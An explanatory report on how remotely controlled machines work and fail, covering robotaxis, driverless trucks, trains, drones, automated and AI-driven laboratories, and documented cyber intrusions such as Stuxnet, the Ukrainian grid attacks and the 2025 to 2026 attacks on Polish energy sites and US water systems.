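Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 262 Yutong buses in late 2025. It commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents, without testing any buses. The review is therefore better evidence of the makers' promises than of their buses' actual capabilities. Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access and updates.

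Norway's government still allows the buses, but it has proposed security guidance for buyers and an exemption that would let them choose a bus with a combustion engine where security requires it, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). The exemption would widen the choice of suppliers, but a new diesel bus may have the same kind of connection.

### Robotaxis

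Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 driverless taxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service gave 15 million rides in 2025 and covered 15 US cities by late October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

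California publishes more detail than other states. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 Waymo cars are in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). That works out to an average of at most about 24 rides per car per day.

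The Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, some of them only for testing. It drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Waymo drove 54 million kilometres in California alone over the same three months, although nearly half of that was without a passenger. Ride counts are easier to compare than distances. Baidu reported about 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the fourth quarter of 2025.

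The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had each reported more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026. With Waymo's fleet, the total is at least 7,000, or roughly one for every 48,000 connected cars. China also has small driverless vans that carry parcels to neighbourhood depots. One maker, Neolix, reported more than 10,000 by the end of 2025, so the vans may well outnumber the robotaxis.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

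In remote driving, a person outside the car steers, accelerates and brakes it over a network, giving that one car their full attention while it moves. The German company Vay uses remote drivers in Las Vegas to deliver rental cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves.

Remote assistance takes much less work. Suppose a robotaxi reaches a street where cones block one lane and a worker is waving. The car stops and sends camera images to an agent, who indicates that the other lane is open. The car's software can reject this advice, and it still plans the path, steers and brakes. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not continuously monitor the cars and respond only when a car requests help.

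Delay is one reason for this arrangement. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. An agent in the Philippines therefore sees the street a quarter of a second late, and the reply takes another quarter of a second to arrive. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in that half second. The delay could be disastrous if the agent were working the brakes, but it hardly matters when the agent is advising a stopped car.

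Some companies also allow limited remote driving. Tesla's staff can take over a robotaxi at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour. Waymo said it had never used this outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

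In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their agents step in, but California data partly covers Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, about four per 100 rides. That is around 1,760 a day, or a little less than one per car per day.

If the rest of the fleet needed help equally often, 70 agents would each handle about two stops an hour. They would have plenty of spare time on an average day, so the company presumably staffs for its busiest moments. It had too few agents in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many Waymo cars requested confirmation before crossing junctions, the requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked the streets.

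Agents can also give wrong advice. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Markey wants stricter regulation, and his office cites this case against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The case shows that an agent can influence a car without operating its controls, but one incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

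### Depots and driverless trucks

Waymo's California cars each drove up to about 170 miles (270 kilometres) a day, so most of them probably need charging every day. At a typical depot, a worker plugs in the cable, removes rubbish and lost phones, and wipes the sensors. Other staff change tyres and repair damage. After a collision, a US response team talks to the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

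A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a robotaxi, so in early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to close the doors. Powered doors would make this unnecessary, but a robotaxi fleet without depot workers would still run out of charge within a day or two.

Driverless trucks on public roads are at an earlier stage. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, although the observer was not supposed to drive. Kodiak supplied trucks that haul sand to oil wells in West Texas, largely on private roads, where there is less traffic and the route seldom changes.

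Besides driving, a truck driver connects the trailer's air hoses and checks the tyres. US rules also require the driver of a broken-down truck to put warning triangles on the road, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. The regulator first refused an exemption, but in October 2025 it gave Aurora temporary permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

### Trains

Trains are easier to automate than cars because the track steers them. A computer has to control the speed, stop at the right place and keep a safe distance from the train in front. On London's Victoria line, computers have driven the trains between stations since 1968, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and presses a button to depart. Trains on the Docklands Light Railway, also in London, have no cab, but an attendant on board operates the doors and can drive the train if necessary.

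Fully driverless metros need no staff on board. Lille opened one in 1983, and by 2018 there were about 1,000 kilometres of such lines in 42 cities. Many more have opened since, including Riyadh's 176-kilometre network. Paris converted its oldest line to driverless operation in 2011 and 2012, which required doors along the platform edges to keep people off the track.

Control-room staff can hold trains, change the timetable and close a section of line, typically over the operator's own network (level 2). If a train fails in a tunnel, someone usually has to walk to it and drive it from a small control panel, or lead the passengers out. Mechanics and cleaners work on the trains at the depot.

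Main lines are harder to automate because they have level crossings, fallen trees and many types of train. On the high-speed line between Beijing and Zhangjiakou, trains drive themselves at up to 350 kilometres an hour while a driver watches from the cab. Freight trains also need people on the ground. Workers in most of Europe still join wagons by hand with a heavy screw coupling. American wagons couple automatically, but someone has to connect the brake hoses.

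Train staffing depends on rules and labour agreements as well as technology. In 2024 the US rail regulator adopted a rule that generally requires two crew members on a freight train. Computers can drive the trains on two New York subway lines, but most of those trains still carry both a driver and a conductor.

As with cars, far more trains can be stopped remotely than driven remotely. By the end of 2020, US railways had equipped about 57,500 miles (92,500 kilometres) of route with a system that brakes a train if it is about to pass a stop signal or exceed certain speed limits. A dispatcher hundreds of kilometres away can stop a train by setting the signal, but cannot make a parked locomotive move.

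### Drones

Most working drones can fly a planned route without anyone on the controls. The need for people on the ground varies much more.

| Phase | Zipline's older delivery plane | Delivery drone with a charging dock | Crop sprayer | Large military drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and loading | Staff fit the battery and package | A shop worker loads the order | A crew fills the tank | A ground crew fuels and loads it |
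| Launch | Staff place it on a catapult | Software | Software, after a person starts it | Often a local crew |
| Flight | Software, with a person supervising | Software, with a person supervising | Software, with a person nearby | A distant crew, with an autopilot |
| Delivery or other task | Software releases a parachute | Software lowers the package on a line | Software controls the spray | A person decides on any use of weapons |
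| Recovery | A wire catches it and staff take it down | Software lands it on the dock | Software lands it | Often a local crew |
| Battery or fuel | Staff change the battery | The dock charges it | A crew changes the battery | A ground crew refuels it |

Zipline, an American drone company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda, passed two million deliveries in January 2026, after almost ten years of operation. Waymo gives that many rides in California in about six weeks. Zipline's newer drones charge on a dock, so they don't need a catapult or battery changes, but they still have to be loaded. Police forces and industrial sites use similar docks for camera drones, which have nothing to load and can fly repeatedly until something needs cleaning or repair.

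Crop-spraying drones need far more work by people. DJI, the largest drone maker, estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. A drone that carries 40 litres and sprays 15 litres per hectare would need 30 flights to cover an 80-hectare farm. Someone would have to refill the tank after each flight and often change the battery too. Software does nearly all the flying, but without a crew the drone would stop within minutes.

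Military drones also depend on people nearby. A pilot in Nevada can fly a large American drone over another continent through a satellite link, but a crew at an airfield within the drone's range must maintain, fuel and load it. Small drones need less equipment but far more people in total. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small, video-guided drones in 2025. A pilot usually flies each one and chooses the target, while teammates prepare the drone and its battery and carry them to the launch site.

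Some of these drones can follow a target on their own once the operator has selected it, so they can complete the flight even if jamming cuts the link. Policy determines how much more the software is allowed to do. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

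## Laboratories

Automated laboratories depend on people for supplies, but they use such small amounts of liquid that they can often run overnight between visits, while a crop-spraying drone stops within minutes unless a crew refills it. They also suit distant users because experiments usually produce data, which can return over the same connection that brought the request.

Laboratory automation takes three main forms. A single automated instrument does one job, such as moving measured amounts of liquid between tubes, and a person loads and removes the samples. A cloud laboratory has many instruments, and customers elsewhere order experiments on them through software. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next experiment.

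A laboratory can be both cloud-based and self-driving. Cloud laboratories are at level 3 of remote control because they receive orders over the internet. A single instrument is often at level 1. A self-driving laboratory is also at level 1 if its algorithm runs on a computer in the same room and accepts no outside commands.

### Choosing the next experiment

Mixing colours is a cheap and harmless way to test a self-driving laboratory. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of choosing experiments, Bayesian optimisation and an AI agent.

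Suppose a laboratory wants to match a shade of green by mixing blue and yellow dye. It has tried 20%, 50% and 80% blue, and a camera has scored their distance from the target as 30, 9 and 12. A parabola through those three points is lowest at about 61% blue. The laboratory could try that mixture next, but the parabola could be wrong, and trying 35%, which is farther from the tested mixtures, might reveal more. A Bayesian optimiser calculates this trade-off by estimating how uncertain each prediction is. A general version of the rule, in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), adds the expected usefulness of a result to the information it would provide, then subtracts the experiment's cost and risk.

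Either way, the algorithm chooses only among options that people have set up. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that people normally fix the goal, workflow and instruments before the experiments begin. In the dye example, the algorithm could not discover that a third dye works better unless someone had connected a bottle of it.

### One protein, from request to data

The best-documented recent example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI's model GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a harmless protein that glows green. The method uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones, so each experiment is a small mixture of liquids. One round went roughly as follows:

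1. The team gave GPT-5 the goal, the available ingredients and their prices.
2. GPT-5 designed a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. It held 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, which left 72 wells for reference samples and controls.
3. A checking program rejected designs with unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed.
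4. Ginkgo's software turned each accepted design into instructions for the machines.
5. Robot arms and a track carried the plate between dispensers, which filled the wells.
6. The plate spent about 20 hours in an incubator, and then a reader measured how brightly each well glowed.
7. Software converted the brightness into protein yields and returned them to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

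Once the system had its supplies, steps 2 to 7 could run without anyone touching a sample. Staff still had to make the cell extract, prepare the stock solutions, load everything and remove the used plates. The six rounds used 480 test plates, and each needed its own plate of ingredients, so staff had about 960 plates to load and clear away over six months.

Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the machine protocols. In the first round, results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 detected the problem in the data but could not physically inspect the stock solutions. Staff tested them by hand and changed several that were forming solids or dispensing inaccurately, after which typical variation fell to 17%.

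Only two of the 480 plates had fundamentally flawed designs. In one, GPT-5 added extra ingredients that overfilled the wells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what seems to be the same error as a negative amount of water, and reports that the technicians noticed it and ran the experiment anyway. In the other plate, a unit-conversion bug removed all the ingredients GPT-5 had chosen except two sugars, and no protein formed. Both errors only wasted materials, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to laboratory equipment can also damage it or injure someone.

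The best recipe the automated system found cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published one. That comparison comes from tests in small tubes that people filled by hand. The same recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Results jumped in the fourth round, but by then staff had improved the cell extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the rival recipe. Smith and colleagues compare GPT-5's recipes with that recipe, not with what a simpler algorithm might have found using the same 480 plates. The recipes may not work well for other proteins, either. When the team used one to make 12 others, only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test.

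### Coscientist and A-Lab

Two systems from 2023 made this kind of work famous. One of them, Coscientist, connected OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 to web search, instrument manuals, laboratory equipment and a program for running code. It planned and carried out chemistry experiments, including a common type of reaction that uses palladium to join two molecules. People still carried the plates between instruments but did not make the experimental decisions. At Ginkgo, robot arms and a track now move the plates.

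A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, works with powders, which are harder for machines to handle than liquids. Its robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. A critique covered by Chemistry World concluded that none of the 41 was new.

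Part of the disagreement was about how to read the X-ray patterns. An unfamiliar pattern can come from a new material or from a mixture of two known crystal structures (Helix, a Northwestern University magazine, 2026). In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* removed one compound that had been in the training data and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40, leaving four inconclusive. That would make the success rate 36 out of 57, or 63%. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

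The correction weakens A-Lab as evidence that machines can make discoveries unsupervised. A-Lab is still much stronger evidence that software can operate a powder laboratory, because nobody disputes that the robots mixed, heated and scanned the samples.

### Clearing faults from bed

Sources differ on how independent even A-Lab is. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) describes it as running with no human supervision, and calls that much autonomy too risky for national facilities shared by many research groups. But *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the line. The robots can work through the night because a graduate student is on call to receive the alert, log in from home, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

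Some of these repairs may become remote too. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people used a robot arm to clear three simulated faults: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped glass vial. They steered the arm with a knob that moves in every direction and watched through a camera on the arm's wrist. They finished faster when separate keys controlled some of the arm's rotations than when the knob controlled everything.

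The study had few participants, and the knob and arm were connected to the same workstation, so it provides little evidence about working over a slow link from another city. A remote operator also needs an arm that still works and can reach the fault. Someone would have to come in to deal with broken glass under a furnace. Software that recovers from faults without help remains immature, according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026).

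### Setting up a different experiment

Like a factory cell, a self-driving laboratory is much better at repeating a procedure than at starting a new one. Several projects in 2026 have tried to reduce the programming a new procedure requires. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot, but an expert still needs to check the work (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*).

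*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that identifies what a laboratory lacks for a given experiment, then builds a simulation of the room, writes the software that controls the instruments and develops the robot movements. To make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light, the system developed a procedure with 19 robotic stages. The robots filled 96 wells, sealed them, kept them at 60°C for eight hours and measured the light. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans.

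Bai and colleagues say the system can start from an empty room, but in that case it produces only a layout and software. People still have to buy the instruments, carry them in and connect them. The quantum-dot run shows that AI can now do much of the engineering that used to require specialists, at least where suitable robots are already in place.

Other recent work focuses on choosing good experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that Eve now proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results with little human help. A Toronto group's robots tested 30 candidates in two hours during a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene.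 *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that the search took five weeks instead of an estimated 60 weeks, and credits both the automation and the chemists' ability to correct the algorithm's reasoning.

### How many there are and what they could do

Very few cloud laboratories are open to outside customers. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, written in March 2026, names three main providers: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. It also cites a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND that found 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, most of them apparently serving only their owners.

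Self-driving laboratories are more numerous but harder to count. The *Global Self-Driving Lab (SDL) List* from the Acceleration Consortium, a research network based in Toronto, has about 40 entries. A few seem to be software with no laboratory attached, and A-Lab and Eve are missing. The total could be from several dozen to a few hundred, depending largely on whether a pipetting robot connected to a laptop counts as a self-driving laboratory.

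The US Department of Energy is funding an autonomous lab with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and the drug company Novo is buying one from Ginkgo for its site in Massachusetts, according to Chowdhry in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*.

One way to estimate what these laboratories could do is to compare their equipment with what researchers use. A pharmaceutical or biotechnology company needs about 250 instrument models, according to an article in *Drug Discovery and Development* that reflects Emerald's view. Carnegie Mellon University's shared facility has more than 80 major instruments. Ginkgo's laboratory had more than 70 instruments in March 2026 (Wild, 2026, *The Autonomous Lab*). By May the company expected to connect about 105 robotic carts with one instrument each (Index.vn, *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 earnings call highlights*).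 Some of these instruments are probably duplicates, so even well-equipped sites seem to have less than half the range of models such a company needs.

A facility can complete an experiment only if it can do every step, so small gaps in its equipment rule out many experiments. If a facility can do 90% of the steps that researchers ask for, and a typical experiment has ten, it can complete only about 35% of experiments (0.9 to the power of 10). A reasonable guess is that today's facilities could handle between a tenth and a third of the common kinds of molecular biology experiment, where most samples are liquids in standard plates. The share would be much lower for work with animals, field samples or home-made apparatus.

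Automated laboratories are a tiny fraction of the world's laboratories, even if there are a few hundred of them. *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* (SelectScience, 2026) reports that only 5% of laboratories used AI agents in full production, based on a January 2026 survey of 113 life-science professionals by the company Cenevo. The share of work done by automated laboratories also depends on what is counted. Ginkgo and OpenAI tested 36,000 mixtures in one campaign, so automated laboratories would make up a much larger share of samples than of research projects.

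Price and setup effort also limit which experiments are worth sending to these labs. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Ginkgo's prices have started at $39 a run since March 2026, but someone first has to adapt the procedure to its machines, which makes little sense for an experiment a student could do by hand in an afternoon.

### Checks on orders and customers

Customers usually talk with the provider's staff to set up a procedure, so the staff can ask what it is for. At its launch, Ginkgo Bioworks invited scientists to submit a procedure and receive a feasibility report and a price. Providers can also verify a customer's identity and screen the materials and requested steps for signs of danger. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* recommends common standards and laws, so that a customer turned away by one provider cannot simply go to another.

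As experiments get easier to set up, these conversations may become shorter or disappear, and deliberate screening would have to replace them. Laboratories that companies buy for their own use have no outside provider to review requests, so they depend on the owner's rules. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that export controls are also poorly suited to cloud laboratories. The controls were designed mainly for goods and know-how that cross borders, but a cloud laboratory's customer can be abroad while the equipment and samples stay where they are.

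## What remote intrusions have physically done

A cloud laboratory can turn away a suspicious customer, but the owner of a pump or breaker may not notice an intruder until the machine stops. Intrusions show what equipment does when someone controls it remotely against the owner's wishes, so they help check estimates made from lists of actuators and levels.

In some intrusions, the owner loses remote control of a machine, or only its readings, and the machine keeps running under its local controller. In others, the machine stops, or moves when it shouldn't, until someone corrects it. Occasionally, equipment breaks and the owner has to replace it.

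### Centrifuges and steelworks

Stuxnet, software that security researchers discovered in 2010, caused the best-known case of equipment damage. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges (tall tubes that spin extremely fast) separated one form of uranium from another. For short periods, weeks apart, it drove the centrifuges' motors well above their normal speed or slowed them almost to a standstill, while the operators' screens displayed normal readings.

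The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran took about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. Nobody outside Iran knows how many the software broke, because this type of centrifuge often failed on its own. Technicians replaced the centrifuges, and the plant kept producing enriched uranium.

The scale of remote control also doesn't account for attacks like the one on Natanz. The plant had no connection to the internet, so its centrifuges were at level 1 and nobody abroad could send them a live command. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it and followed them unsupervised. A level-1 machine can therefore carry out instructions written far away, though whoever wrote them can't watch the result and adjust.

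The evidence for the second case is much thinner. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, reported in 2014 that intruders had reached the controls of a German steel mill. Control components failed one after another, staff could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered "massive" damage. The agency's account is about a paragraph long and omits the mill's name, the date of the intrusion, what broke, how long repairs took and how staff made the furnace safe. If the account is right, losing control at a bad moment may have been enough to cause the damage, without any harmful command to the furnace, because even stopping a furnace full of molten iron takes careful handling.

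In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video that appeared to show molten steel pouring onto the floor of the Khuzestan Steel Company in Iran and starting a fire. Workers seem to leave the area shortly beforehand. The company said it had to stop production because of technical problems after a cyberattack, but its chief executive said it had thwarted the attack and prevented damage to the production lines. A local news channel reported that the plant was idle at the time because of a power cut. Both the group and the company had reasons to distort what happened. The fire in the video looks real, but how much equipment it ruined is unknown.

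### Power cuts, cold flats and an open valve

Intruders have interrupted services more often than they have wrecked machinery. On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. At one company, 30 substations shut down and about 80,000 customers lost power, or some 2,700 per substation. As in Italy, a few substations supply many homes.

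Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within one to six hours. The intruders had also disabled some of the devices that carried commands to the substations. More than two months later, the companies' control centres were still not fully working, and staff were still operating breakers on site.

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, intruders shut down a transmission substation north of Kyiv. It had been carrying about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of what the city uses at that hour. Engineers switched to manual operation and restored the supply in a little over an hour. In 2019, the security company Dragos argued that the intruders had also tried to disable protective relays, so that equipment might be damaged when the engineers restored power. That attempt failed. Dragos inferred the plan from software the intruders left behind,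 which is stronger evidence of their intent than of the damage that would have followed.

In January 2024, controllers in the district heating network of Lviv, in western Ukraine, began to report false measurements, and the system pumped cold water to more than 600 apartment blocks. Residents went without heat for almost two days in below-freezing weather. Heat took longer to restore than electricity, perhaps partly because a heating network has to warm its water, pipes and radiators again, whereas closing a breaker restores a home's power at once.

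In April 2025, an intruder fully opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. It stayed open for about four hours before anyone noticed, and staff then closed it. The valve released 497 litres a second above the required minimum flow, or about 7 million litres in all. The extra flow used some 2.5% of the capacity of the riverbed below, which could take around 20,000 litres a second. Nothing flooded and nobody was hurt. One could have predicted this outcome quite well from the list of physical limits, because the valve's size limited how much water the intruder could release.

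In 2013 an Iranian intruder reached the controls of the Bowman Dam, a small dam in Rye Brook, New York. The controls could normally open and close a sluice gate, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance, so nothing moved. Someone scanning for remotely controllable dams would probably still have counted the dam.

### Oldsmar, where the attack may not have happened

In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water of Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000 people. An operator had watched the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic, rise more than a hundredfold on his screen. He changed it back immediately, and the water never became dangerous. City officials said that treated water takes a day or more to reach customers and that sensors would have detected the change before then.

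The story became a standard example of what remote intruders could do. Two years later, the man who was city manager when it happened called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident.

In 2011, a pump failed at a small water district in Illinois, and federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A state intelligence centre had blamed Russian hackers, but the supposed intruder was the district's own contractor, who had logged in while on holiday in Russia.

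The physical part of the Oldsmar account is probably accurate. A setpoint changed, an operator reversed it, and the water in the pipes gave him hours to spare. All of this would be equally true if the cause had been a typing error, so the account can't support any claim about how often outsiders attempt such changes.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's national cyber-incident team, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that they damaged remote terminal units at the substations where the farms connect to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer get readings from the farms or send them commands, but the farms kept generating electricity.

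They could do so because the damaged units were communication links, and turbines and solar inverters have their own controllers. The village tank would behave the same way if it lost its radio link.

Without remote control, the distribution company could not have reduced a wind farm's output from its control room if a line had become overloaded that afternoon. Someone would have had to travel through the snow to the substation, because such substations normally have no staff. In two cases the intruders also disabled a protective relay, which would not restart.

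CERT Polska judged that the intruders' access might have let them stop the farms from generating. Even if all 30 had stopped at once, the loss would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The sites' combined output matters more to the grid than their number, as it did with the Chinese-made inverters.

The intruders also targeted a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They tried to destroy data on its office computers and servers, but security software blocked them, and the attack had no physical effect.

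For seven months, that seemed to be the whole story. Then CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had lost some of its machinery on the same morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* gives the sequence:

1. The intruders became active in the plant's control network at about 5:30 a.m.
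2. At about 7:00, controllers stopped and locked the staff out. A steam turbine shut down, and so did the equipment that purifies water for the plant's own use.
3. Staff began to recover the controllers at about 7:30. They wiped them and reloaded saved copies of the control programs.
4. The intruders stayed in the network until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours they and the staff were working on the same systems.

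The plant briefly stopped producing heat and electricity together, but no customer lost either. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. The design of such plants probably helped too. Many can send steam around the turbine to the heating system, and they often store enough purified water to cover a short stoppage. A district heating network also holds a lot of warm water.

Staff here could not recover by operating equipment by hand, as they did when closing breakers in Ukraine, because a steam turbine's speed needs correcting too often. They had to get the computers working again, which they could do only because they had kept copies of the programs. One controller never restarted, even after a reset. It seems to be the plant's only permanent loss, and another computer can replace it.

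### US water systems, July 2026

Seven months after the Polish attacks, intruders targeted water and sewage systems across the United States. US intelligence officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the US, but the government had not formally blamed anyone by mid-August. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, by McLaughlin (2026), quotes Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, as saying he could not recall so many simultaneous targets "with operational impact".

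More than 30 of the targets were in Minnesota. The clearest stoppage there was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. On the morning of 27 July, an operator noticed that the water tower needed refilling but the well wasn't pumping. The mayor, Nate George, told MPR News that the plant had electricity but no working controls (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). While staff looked for the cause, the city asked residents to use less water.

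According to George's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin says workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Both accounts could be true if workers started the pump by hand first and reloaded the software afterwards.

No residents lost water. The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), and 90 minutes is about 3% of that. The tower was already due for a refill, so the margin was smaller, but the city probably still had many hours of water left. Residents would have run out only if the well had stayed off for most of those hours, even though staff could walk into the plant and start it.

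The plant was working again long before its remote control was restored. A week later, Braham was still keeping the plant off the internet, and its two-person public works department was running it manually. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) quotes George as saying that nobody could change the treatment without being "physically there inside the plant". Braham had in effect moved its waterworks from level 3 to level 1 or lower, which took more staff time.

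In Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, 14 lift stations went offline at about 12:30 a.m. on the same Monday, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). Lift stations pump sewage up from low-lying streets. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. The city disconnected its systems from outside networks and sent crews to the sites.

The lift stations may well have kept pumping on their local controls. The city called the incident a communications problem, and its public works director said crews had to go out to make sure everything was running properly. If the pumps had stopped unnoticed, the sewers would have filled and sewage could have backed up into basements. The water supply was never affected. City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that the city had its connections back by Tuesday afternoon, about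 a day and a half later.

If each visit took 20 minutes, including the drive, a single crew would need more than five hours to check all sixteen sites. A lift station that failed just after the crew left might go unnoticed until the next round. Plymouth brought in extra staff, which a city of Braham's size couldn't have done.

Other places were affected less severely. South St. Paul ran its drinking water system manually, according to WNOV (2026), and Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Some of its automatic controls had failed, but City of Maple Plain (2026) said staff kept water and sewage services running without interruption. Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring but maintained service, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026).

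### Boil-water notices and the missing pressure

The official accounts of that week seem to contradict each other. Minnesota officials said the water was safe and did not ask residents to change their drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Two days later, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". That day, the FBI and EPA also mentioned loss of pressure and flooding in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

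Most of the contradiction arises because Minnesota's officials were describing only their state, while the federal agencies were describing the whole country. The best-documented loss of pressure was in Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority serves more than 250,000 people. A pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers in the north of the county with little or no water. Crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m., and the authority lifted its boil-water notice the next day after tests showed that the water was safe, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*.

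A boil-water notice also doesn't establish harm. When pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep into cracked pipes, so utilities tell people to boil their water after a serious loss of pressure, before anyone knows whether it is contaminated. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) reports that the notices after the attacks were precautionary. Braham's request to use less water concerned supply, so it doesn't conflict with the state's assurance about water quality.

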